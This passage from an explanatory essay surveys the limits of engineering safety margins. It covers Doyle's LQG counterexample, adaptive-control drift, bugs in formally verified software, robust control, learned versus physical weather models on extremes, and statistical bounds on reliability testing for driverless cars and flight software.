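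The guarantee also assumes that the controller receives an exact measurement of every variable. Engineers often have only a few noisy measurements and use a Kalman filter to estimate the rest. The filter runs a copy of the model alongside the real system and keeps correcting it towards the measurements. If the model is right, the filter is optimal too, and so is the combination of filter and controller. In 1978 John Doyle, then at Honeywell, settled an open question by proving that this combination has no guaranteed margins.

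His counterexample has two variables and one noisy measurement. Let q again be the weight on deviations, and σ the strength of the random disturbances relative to the measurement noise. The system is unstable if m reaches

1 + 1/(df), with d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

When q and σ are both 1, this limit is 1.056, and the remaining stability conditions give a lower limit of 0.92. The optimal controller therefore becomes unstable if the actuator is 6% stronger or 8% weaker than expected. When q and σ are both 10,000, an actuator only 0.01% too strong causes instability. This happens because the filter's copy of the model contains the wrong actuator strength, so its estimates become inaccurate whenever the controller acts, and the controller then responds to them.

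In Doyle's example, raising q and σ makes the design more sensitive to errors, though he observed that engineers had often raised them to make designs less sensitive. He advised checking the margins of every design individually. He also suggested designing the filter as if there were extra noise, which makes it rely less on its copy of the model. If the designer of the first system (q = σ = 1) pretends that the actuator adds noise a million times as strong as the real disturbance, the range of safe actuator strengths widens to between 0.52 and 6 times the expected value. The filter is then no longer optimal and passes on more measurement noise.

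### Adaptive control

Aircraft handle differently at different speeds and altitudes, so fixed control settings may not suit a whole flight. An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs, so the designer needs to know less in advance. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved several adaptive schemes stable for systems with unknown constants. But the proofs assumed that the designer knew the system's relative degree, roughly the number of smoothing stages between a command and its effect.

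In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues objected that it is unrealistic to assume a complete model, because every physical system has fast responses that its model leaves out. In their example, the designer models the system as dy/dt = −y + 2u, but the real system has an extra stage that settles about fifteen times faster than the rest. At a frequency of one radian per second, the extra stage changes the size of the response by only 0.4%.

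Suppose first that the controller feeds the output back with a fixed gain k, starting at the 0.65 that Rohrs and colleagues used. In the designer's model, the system is stable for every positive k. With the extra stage, it becomes unstable when k passes about 17.

The adaptive scheme changes k at a rate proportional to the measured output multiplied by the error. A small regular disturbance in the measurement, such as hum from the electricity supply, appears in both the measured output and the error. A wave multiplied by itself is never negative, so the product keeps pushing k in the same direction. In one simulation, the output seemed settled for hundreds of seconds while k kept rising, and then the system became unstable.

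Rohrs and colleagues found the same drift with a constant command and disturbances of every frequency they tried, including a constant offset. The time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, so halving the remaining disturbance quadrupled that time but didn't prevent instability. At 16.1 radians per second, where the system and its extra stage together delay a signal by half a cycle, a self-reinforcing oscillation could also cause instability.

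Karl Johan Åström, whose own adaptive controller was among those they criticised, replied in a commentary printed with the paper. He thought the constant command was the main problem. It contains only enough information to determine one setting, but the scheme was adjusting two, so the two could drift together along a line of combinations that fitted equally well. He summed up his advice as "don't fit a model to bad data", and proposed either using a command that varies slowly and strongly enough or switching off the adaptation when the signals contain too little information.

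Rohrs and colleagues accepted that a more varied command signal can help, but warned that the errors it protects against may be extremely small. They recommended keeping a controller known to be stable as a backup. A later MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, says that finding usable stability margins for adaptive systems long remained an open problem. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues offer a solution that keeps the adjusted settings within a boundary. It applies to linear systems in which the controller can measure every variable, a condition the optimal regulator's margins also depend on.

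### Verified software

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a mathematical specification and having a computer check each step of the proof. Program code is an exact mathematical object, so the proof should leave less room for error than a model of a bridge does. Some researchers also propose formal verification for AI systems.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three formally verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Each system coordinates copies of data on several servers, a task known for subtle mistakes. They searched for more than eight months and found 16 bugs.

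| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a request arrived in two pieces |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | After the prover crashed, a build tool reported that any program had passed |

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* reports no bugs in the proved protocols, despite a specific search for them. Mature unverified systems have many such bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. Most of the bugs the study did find were in a few hundred lines of connecting code. Chapar, for example, used algorithms designed for a reliable network but sent its messages by UDP, which can lose or repeat them.

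The IronFleet bug was only in the specification, since the program did filter out repeated requests. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never meant to guarantee this filtering. That may be fair, but someone who relied on the proof could easily have expected it to cover repeated requests.

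Three research prototypes are a small sample, but more recent work on widely used software shows a similar pattern. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries with verified parts, nine of them in unverified code. One of the thirteen caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Cryspen, which develops the libraries, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, then claimed three such bugs in its *Cryspen Series* (2026), two in a specification and one in a proof documented as complete.

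The two companies disagree about how serious this is, but Cryspen's own account of an older library, HACL*, is consistent with the pattern. In nine years, developers found errors in its specifications twice. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C code, which was only 1,800 lines long, compared with 135,000 lines generated from verified code.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports 105 million runs of a verified compression program on deliberately awkward inputs. The program's own code had no memory errors. The runs exposed two bugs, both in parts the proofs did not cover, and one of them was in the runtime of Lean, the language used to write the program and its proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean itself, since fixed, that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear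 to pass.

Verification can be worthwhile even if it finds few bugs. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports no new memory-safety vulnerabilities in that heavily tested code, but the effort found missing safety annotations and incorrect documentation. Each verified function also now has a proof that covers all inputs within the proof's scope, instead of evidence from a limited number of tests.

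AI is making such proofs much cheaper. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an AI system given the specification and a trusted library to build on wrote the proofs for production code in 11.4 hours for $467. The proofs cover the portable version of the code but not the faster versions for particular processors. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which also reports using AI to write verified programs, calls specifications "the remaining risk" because nobody can prove that a specification is adequate. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) adds that an organisation rushing to release software may weaken the specification until the proof passes.

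Developers are responding by checking what their proofs cover and what they assume. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found, partly by dropping, repeating and reordering messages. They also broke programs on purpose to see whether the verifier would reject them. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes how engineers who verified parts of Microsoft's SymCrypt library mark the verified code in the source and compare their model of processor instructions with real processors.

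### Putting the error into the model

In the 1980s, Doyle and other control engineers developed robust control, a mathematical way to deal with errors in the model. The designer sets a bound on how wrong the model might be and looks for a controller that works for every system within that bound.

The basic tool is the small-gain theorem. Let L be the gain around the feedback loop according to the model, which was AB in Black's amplifier, and let T = L/(1 + L). Suppose the real system's response differs from the model's by a factor 1 + Δ. The designer doesn't know Δ, but knows that its size is at most W at each frequency. The real loop is on the edge of instability when

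1 + L(1 + Δ) = (1 + L)(1 + TΔ) = 0

If the design is stable according to the model, 1 + L is never zero, so this can happen only when TΔ = −1. As long as the omitted part is itself stable, the designer can therefore rule out instability by ensuring that

|T| × W < 1 at every frequency

A signal that passes once through the controlled system and once through the model's error must come back smaller than it started, so it cannot build up.

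This test would have exposed the weakness in Doyle's example. When q and σ are both 1, |T| reaches about 18, so the condition allows an error of only 1/18, or 5.6%, in the actuator's strength. For the one-variable regulator with a = 1 and k = 3, |T| never exceeds 1.5, so the condition allows an error of 67%.

It also supplies the limit missing from the model in Rohrs and colleagues' example. Suppose tests show that the model's fractional error is at most ω/7 at a frequency of ω radians per second, which is 14% at one radian per second and 100% at seven. For a fixed feedback gain k, |T| × ω/7 is less than 2k/7 at every frequency, so every gain up to 3.5 is safe. The true limit is 17, so the designer gives up some performance, but the guarantee covers every system within the bound and the designer doesn't need to work out what the extra stage is.

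The guarantee holds only if the model's error stays within the assumed bound. Suppose the model omits a vibration at 10 radians per second with 2% damping, like that of the lightly damped structure described earlier. At that frequency the model's error is about 2,500%, while the assumed bound was 143%. The system is then unstable at any gain above about 0.2, so the supposedly safe gain of 3.5 would shake it apart. Like a knockdown factor, the bound has to come from measurement or physical knowledge.

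### Which errors a margin can cover

These failures had different kinds of causes, and a safety margin protects against only some of them.

The easiest modelling error to deal with is a wrong parameter value in a model that has the right form. A margin can cover this error if the designer knows roughly how large it might be and how strongly it affects the result. An actuator 10% stronger than expected is harmless to the one-variable regulator but makes Doyle's controller unstable.

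An unmodelled effect is harder to guard against, because a margin helps only if it applies to the quantity that the effect changes. Knockdown factors cover dents because dents reduce strength and the tested cylinders had dents. At Tacoma Narrows, extra strength against a steady wind would not have stopped the twisting from growing. Once engineers understood flutter, they could put a margin on the wind speed at which it starts. In the adaptive control example, reducing the disturbance only delayed the failure, so the rule for adjusting the gain had to change.

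When a design is used outside the range in which it was validated, a negligible effect can become dominant, and tests within that range can't show how large a margin is needed. Chapar's algorithms were sound on a reliable network, but no margin makes them sound on one that repeats messages. The developers could either restrict the program to reliable networks or add code to detect lost and repeated messages.

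If the specification is wrong, a system may do exactly what its designers asked and still fail its users. A margin does not help, because it only makes the system meet the mistaken requirement more reliably. Someone has to compare the specification with what users need, and Fonseca and colleagues recommend that it be tested by people who did not write it.

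## Design from data, and the test case of weather forecasting

Several of these failures began with an effect that the designer's model left out. One response is data-driven design, which relies on measurements of the real system that already include such effects. Weather forecasting is a good test of this approach because forecasters can use a physical model and a data-driven one to predict the weather for the same place and hour, and soon find out which was closer.

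### The argument for learning from data

The statistician Breiman (2001) made an influential statement of the argument in *Statistical Modeling*, which described two cultures among people who analyse data. Some assume that a particular random process produced the data, while others treat the process as unknown and look for an algorithm that predicts well. Breiman thought that statisticians relied far too much on assumed processes, which had led them to "irrelevant theory" and "questionable conclusions". Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, links this view to an early consulting project in which Breiman had to predict the next day's ozone levels from hundreds of variables. Ozone forms when sunlight acts on exhaust fumes, and it drifts with the wind, so anyone who wrote the equations by hand would have had to guess many of the constants.

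Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google made a similar case for language in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They argued that speech recognition and machine translation had succeeded largely because people had already produced huge numbers of transcripts and translations, and that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) extends the argument to most of AI. Sutton wrote that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers who built in their own understanding of the problem eventually lost to those who relied on general methods and more computing power.

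Chess and Go are unusually favourable cases, because their rules are an exact model of the game. A program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result, whereas engineers cannot build and test millions of bridges. Speech and translation are closer to ordinary engineering problems, but an occasional wrong word rarely hurts anyone. These examples are good evidence that learning can beat hand-written models on average, but weaker evidence about rare cases in which an error is dangerous.

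### What learning theory promises

Learning theory gives a guarantee that requires no knowledge of how the system works. Suppose a program chooses among N candidate rules after measuring how often each is wrong on n independent examples. For any one rule, the chance that its true error rate differs from the measured rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The chance of misjudging at least one of the N rules is at most N times as large. If the designer will accept a probability δ of this happening, then

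ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

With a million rules, 10,000 examples and δ at 5%, ε is about 3 percentage points. With a million examples it is 0.3. The number of rules matters much less, since a billion rules and 10,000 examples still give 3.5 points. (Large neural networks have so many possible settings that this formula promises them nothing useful, though they often predict new cases well.)

The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the examples, and it covers only the average error. Suppose a rule is wrong in 1% of ordinary cases and in every case of a rare kind that makes up one in 10,000. Its overall error rate is 1.01%, so the rare failures barely affect it. If conditions change and the rare kind becomes one case in ten, the error rate rises to 10.9%. Such a change is called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested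 and those in which people use it.

### How many examples a correct model saves

In *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Tu and Recht (2018) calculated how much less data a designer needs if they know the form of the system. They considered a linear system with n variables, random disturbances and a fixed feedback controller. The task was to estimate the long-run cost of starting from any given state, where the cost is a weighted sum of squares, as in linear-quadratic control.

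A model-based method fits a matrix to the recorded states that predicts each state from the one before, then calculates the cost from that matrix. The model-free method studied, least-squares temporal difference learning, fits the cost directly without estimating how the system moves. Both learn from data, but the model-based method also uses the fact that the system is linear.

For one family of systems, the expected squared error after T steps is at most proportional to n²/T for the model-based method and at least proportional to n³/T for the model-free method. The model-free method therefore needs more data to reach the same accuracy, by a factor proportional to n. For a drone whose position, speed, tilt and rotation take twelve numbers to describe, it would need a record very roughly twelve times as long. Tu and Recht also proved that, for this family, no method can improve on the model-based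 one by more than a constant factor.

This is probably because the model-based method gets more equations from each step. With ten variables, the matrix used to predict the next state has 100 entries, and each step supplies ten numbers to fit them to, so ten steps could be enough if there were no noise. The cost formula has only 55 unknowns, but the model-free method gets one equation per step, so it needs at least 55 steps.

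The gap was wider for designing a controller. On a simple set of problems, a method that improved the controller by trial and error needed more data, by a multiple that grew as a power of the number of variables and inputs.

These results assume that the system is linear. If it isn't, more data brings the model-based method closer to the best linear model, but that model is still wrong. Suppose its squared error is 1/T plus a permanent 0.01 from the false assumption, while a direct method has a squared error of 10/T. After 100 steps, the errors are 0.02 and 0.10, so the model-based method is much better. The errors are equal after 900 steps, and after 10,000 the model-based method's error is about ten times the direct method's. Tu and Recht mention a common rule of thumb that model-free methods need more data but usually do better eventually.

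The direct method also benefits only if its formula is flexible enough. In Tu and Recht's problem, the formula assumes that the cost is a sum of squares and products of the variables, which is generally untrue of a nonlinear system. A more flexible formula would have more unknowns and need still more data. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on how wrong the model is and how much data the designer has.

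### Two ways to forecast the weather

A physical forecasting model divides the atmosphere into cells and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each. It uses the laws of motion, the conservation of mass and energy, and the ideal gas law to calculate how these values will change over the next few minutes, then updates every cell and repeats. For example, if a wind of 10 metres a second blows into a cell from another 10 kilometres away that is one degree warmer, the cell warms by 0.3 degrees in five minutes.

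The best-known physical model belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its single high-resolution forecast, HRES, uses cells about 9 kilometres across. Thunderstorms can be smaller than that, so modellers represent their average effect with simplified formulas and tune the constants to measurements. Because small errors in the starting conditions grow, ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points. If the temperature exceeds 35°C in 15 of them, the ensemble implies a 30% chance of temperatures that high.

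A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable constants. FourCastNet, an early example from Nvidia, takes 20 variables at about a million grid points and predicts their values six hours later. To forecast five days ahead, it feeds its output back in as input, for twenty steps. Its developers trained it on about 54,000 six-hourly states of the weather from 1979 to 2015. Learned models are slow to train but then run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physical ones.

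Learned weather models soon became accurate too. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GraphCast model beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length. In 2024 it reported that GenCast, which produces an ensemble of forecasts, beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97% of 1,320 combinations. ECMWF began running its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physical one in February 2025. However, these scores are based mostly on ordinary weather, and warnings matter most when the weather is unusual.

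### Training without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by controlling a model's training data. They deleted every training sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Cyclones are stronger when the pressure at their centre is lower, so this removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. They trained FourCastNet on the remaining data. For comparison, they also trained it on the full dataset and on a dataset with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept.

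They then tested each version on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure had fallen below 970 hectopascals, or roughly Category 5. The versions trained with strong storms predicted the deepening fairly well, though they underestimated it. The version trained without them followed each storm down to about 988 hectopascals, but its predicted pressure then fell much more slowly and barely went below 980. When that version started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

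All these versions were about equally accurate on global weather and weak cyclones, so the problem would not have shown up in their usual scores. A forecaster would have seen a forecast of a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign that anything was wrong.

FourCastNet did much better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only one ocean. When they removed those in the western Pacific, for example, it still forecast 3 of the 13 test storms there about as well as the version trained on all the data. The training data always included deep low-pressure storms from outside the tropics, but these didn't help. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. FourCastNet seems to have learned to forecast the missing storms from others that work the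 same way, rather than from any storms with similar pressures.

Physical theory also allows a check on individual forecasts. Above the lowest layer of air, a cyclone's inward push of pressure nearly balances the effects of the wind's curved path and the Earth's rotation:

g dZ/dr = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a number that depends on latitude. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this rule within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when the model was trained on all the storms. It could therefore predict a storm's strength fairly well while getting its structure wrong. Adding the rule as a constraint might not have helped the version trained without strong storms, since its forecasts broke the rule no more noticeably than those of the version trained on all of them.

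FourCastNet is older and cheaper to train than the leading models. Sun and colleagues expect those models to have the same weakness because they learn in the same way, but nobody has repeated the experiment on most of them.

### Record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for events outside the training data without retraining any models. They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind at a land grid point went beyond everything recorded there in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. For 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from the same heatwaves and storms.

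Across all weather in 2020, the learned models GraphCast and Fuxi generally beat HRES on temperature, and every learned model beat it on wind. For record-breaking weather, HRES beat every learned model at almost every forecast length. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions had a soft cap. Some of this growth is normal for any imperfect forecast, because the most extreme weather often has causes that the forecast missed, but HRES showed much less of it.

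Six months later, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was unfair, because developers train GraphCast and similar models to minimise squared error. If 30 and 40 degrees are equally likely tomorrow, and 40 would be a record, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 35. A model trained this way would therefore never predict the record, whereas a single run of a good physical model would have a 50% chance of predicting it.

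This explains why learned models predict too few records, but it doesn't fully explain their larger errors. If the temperature reaches 40, the learned forecast is 5 degrees too low. The physical run is either exactly right or 10 degrees too low, which gives a larger root-mean-square error of 7. With equally good information, HRES should have done worse than the learned models on the records. It must have had better information about these events or a tendency to produce extreme values. Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, a test that penalises exaggeration, and HRES still did better.

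Wessel and colleagues also make a sounder comparison of their own, in which every model gives probabilities. They used surface temperatures over land in 2022 and two learned ensembles, WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) and its successor, WeatherNext 2. For each threshold, they squared the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A forecast of 30% therefore scores 0.09 if no record occurs and 0.49 if one does, and lower scores are better. The table shows their results for forecasts three days ahead, with improvements measured against ECMWF's ensemble.

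| Forecast | Improvement on all temperatures | Improvement on heat records | Records hotter than every ensemble member |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physical ensemble | – | – | 39–45% |
| The same, statistically corrected | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

The last column covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead. The temperature in London on 19 July 2022 was higher than in any of ECMWF's 50 runs, even in the forecast made twelve hours ahead. The learned ensembles, especially WeatherGen, still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

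The corrected version works rather like a knockdown factor. At each grid point, Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's past forecasts with what happened, and used the result to adjust the average and spread of new ones. This removed most of the missed records but overcorrected. Records occurred only 72% as often as the corrected forecasts implied, compared with 97% for WeatherNext 2 and 148% for the uncorrected ensemble.

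These results depend partly on which reconstruction of the weather the forecasts are compared with. The two standard ones are ERA5, which covers many decades on a coarser grid, and the starting conditions of HRES. For 2022, ERA5 contains about 623,000 heat records and the HRES data about 796,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. The table uses the HRES data, on which developers had fine-tuned both learned models. Against ERA5, the physical ensemble was better at forecasting records three days ahead, and the learned models were better at three and a half days. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext 2 outperformed ECMWF's ensemble by 10% at three days and by 19% at three and a half.

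Results for cyclones are more mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, scored ensembles by the probability they assigned to each storm's actual position. On 41 storms from 2025, FGN (the model behind WeatherNext 2) beat ECMWF's ensemble in about 90% of cases. On average, it assigned the true position about two and a half times the probability density that ECMWF's ensemble did. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds, and ECMWF's ensemble was closer. Evacuation planners need accurate forecasts of both position and wind strength, since a forecast that gets the position right but underestimates the winds could lead people to stay at home.

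Unusual tracks may also be harder for learned models to predict. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, an earlier learned model, predicted tracks better than physical models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse than they did on rare storms that turned suddenly.

The heat results and the cyclone experiment are easier to reconcile if local records are distinguished from events with no precedent anywhere in the training data. Forty degrees was a record for London, but it is common in Seville, and global training data include many such days. FourCastNet failed when its training data contained no comparable tropical storm from any region. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because similar weather had occurred in other regions.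 A model's validated range therefore depends on which mechanisms the training data contain and how strongly they act, and local records are only a rough guide to it.

Wessel and colleagues studied one variable in one year, and they say their results don't rule out a problem with extrapolation. But the results show that physical equations don't guarantee a better forecast, since ECMWF's uncorrected ensemble missed two in five heat records.

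### The physics in the training data

Learned models depend heavily on the physical models they compete with, because they are trained on data that a physical model helped produce. This data, ERA5, is a reanalysis, in which ECMWF ran a physical model over past decades and kept adjusting it to fit the available observations. Nobody measured temperature, wind and humidity at a million points every six hours from 1979, so the model's equations filled in most of the gaps. Sun and colleagues found that the balance of forces held in ERA5's strongest cyclones, as they would expect of data from a physical model.

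Most learned models also start each forecast from a physical model's estimate of current conditions, though some newer ones work directly from observations. The success of learned models is therefore weak evidence that data can replace theory, and better evidence that a network can learn from data that theory has organised. A network can also learn the errors in that data. For example, ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, and Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN and GenCast still did so after developers had fine-tuned them on data with stronger winds.

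Hybrid models explicitly combine the two methods. NeuralGCM, from Google Research, solves the equations for large-scale flow and uses a neural network for processes smaller than its grid cells. Wessel and colleagues tested it on 2020 temperatures about 1.5 kilometres above sea level. It beat ECMWF's ensemble except in the shortest forecasts, where its own ensemble had too little spread. It also did better at most thresholds for extreme heat, but the difference for records was not statistically significant. These temperatures are easier to forecast than those at the surface, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table. On this evidence, keeping some of the equations gives no clear advantage in forecasting records.

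Another way to use theory is to add simulated extremes to the training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) until a weather model turned it into a storm like Hurricane Sandy. The altered storm followed a similar path to Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. They suggest using such storms as training data and in emergency planning. However, training on a simulated storm is only as good as the simulation, and nobody can compare this one with a real storm of the same kind. Sun and colleagues prefer to simulate extremes with physics-based models, because networks that generate weather have not yet produced realistic extremes beyond their training data.

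### Why weather is a favourable case

Weather forecasters can check their forecasts within days at hundreds of thousands of grid points, every day for years, while rocket tank designers can't collect failures at that rate. *Data-Driven Methods and AI in Engineering Design* (Afifi, Wittig and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 114 publications on data-driven methods in product development and found that few dealt with validation. It lists too little testing under real-world conditions among the main problems, along with models that engineers find hard to interpret.

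The atmosphere also follows the same laws over every ocean, so a model can learn about storms in one ocean from storms in another. Climate change alters how often some events occur, but predicting a cyclone does not change its course. Fraudsters do change their methods when a bank installs a system to detect them, and people who want a chatbot to misbehave look for requests that its developers did not anticipate. In such settings, a good score on last year's cases is weaker evidence of future performance, because people may deliberately choose new cases that differ from the old ones.

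Forecasters also have the advantage of a second forecast made by another method. Zhang and colleagues recommend continuing to run physical and learned models in parallel. They found that learned models tend to make errors on the same records, possibly because the models share training data. Adding more learned models may therefore help no more than adding pumps that share a cause of failure. When a physical model and a learned model disagree sharply about a storm, a forecaster knows that at least one of them is wrong. But if both started from the same mistaken estimate of today's weather, they may agree on a wrong forecast.

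## How much reliability testing alone can show

Forecasters can measure a weather model's accuracy without knowing how it works, because its errors are common and easy to count. Rare failures are much harder to count. A short calculation gives the number of tests needed, which for some systems is far more than anyone could carry out.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time somebody uses it. A tester runs n independent trials under the same conditions as real use, and none of them fails. The chance of this is (1 − p)^n, so if p is large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make the run less than 5% likely. The largest p they can't rule out satisfies

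(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. To claim less than once in a million with the same confidence, she needs three million trials without a failure.

A system has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. If it fails once in 10,000 uses on average, it will still fail at least once in 3,000 trials about a quarter of the time. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the 3,000 trials then support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 630. Fixing the fault doesn't restore the original claim, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that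 the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be another long run without failures.

### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as American drivers. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, for which the 3/n bound gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

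It takes even longer to show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose the cars cause 20% fewer deaths. Over a billion miles, human drivers would cause an average of 10.9 deaths and the cars 8.7, but chance alone can easily change such a count by three. It takes about five billion miles for the expected difference to be large enough to show with 95% confidence that the cars are safer.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since driven 271 million miles without a human driver, but by running a commercial service. Waymo published its latest analysis of those miles in September 2026. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body for American car insurers, released an independent study, which it summarised in *Waymo's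 driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Areas | Phoenix, San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin |
| Human comparison | Police-reported crash rates in the same areas, weighted towards the places where Waymo drives most | 222 billion miles driven in the same areas and years |
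| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Other main result | 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death | 68% fewer crashes that a person would normally report to the police |

Waymo's figures work out to about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. If Waymo's true average over that distance were above 7.8, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing three or fewer. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain more than a small part of the difference, and if the human figure is right, the true reduction is probably at least 87%.

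The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that Waymo has too few miles so far to analyse fatal crashes separately.

Both comparisons also depend on judgements about the data. Waymo assumes that human drivers fail to report 32% of their crashes with any injury. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in these crashes would be about 74%. In the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, researchers read descriptions of Waymo's crashes and decided which ones a reasonable person would have reported. Carrier Management (2026) reports that 64 driverless crashes qualified, compared with roughly 200 expected at the human rate. Mistakes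 in those decisions could explain the whole difference only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about twice as many crashes as they counted.

A more serious question is which human drivers Waymo's cars should be compared with. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that the average is the right comparison because it is measuring how its cars affect current road safety. That comparison is reasonable for a city deciding whether to admit the cars, but it doesn't show that they drive better than an attentive person in a new car.

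The results are also limited to the places and conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and its cities get little snow. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives the IIHS results by city, which range from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the sample was small and Waymo had 4% more. Applying the combined record to the next software release assumes that the new software is no worse than the versions that produced the record.

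### Flight software

Littlewood and Strigini cite a common requirement for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. They report that even a critical system that just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. The fleet would fly about 100 million hours in that time. By the 3/n bound, demonstrating the required rate would take three billion hours without such a failure, about thirty times as many as the fleet would fly.

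Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated the testing time for a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A single test unit would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 units running at the same time, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what a tester should believe if she starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, her probability that the system will survive another t hours is

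t₀/(t₀ + t)

After a thousand hours without failure, she therefore has even odds of another thousand, but only a 0.1% chance of a million more. She can be confident of the million only if she had good reason to expect it before the test started.

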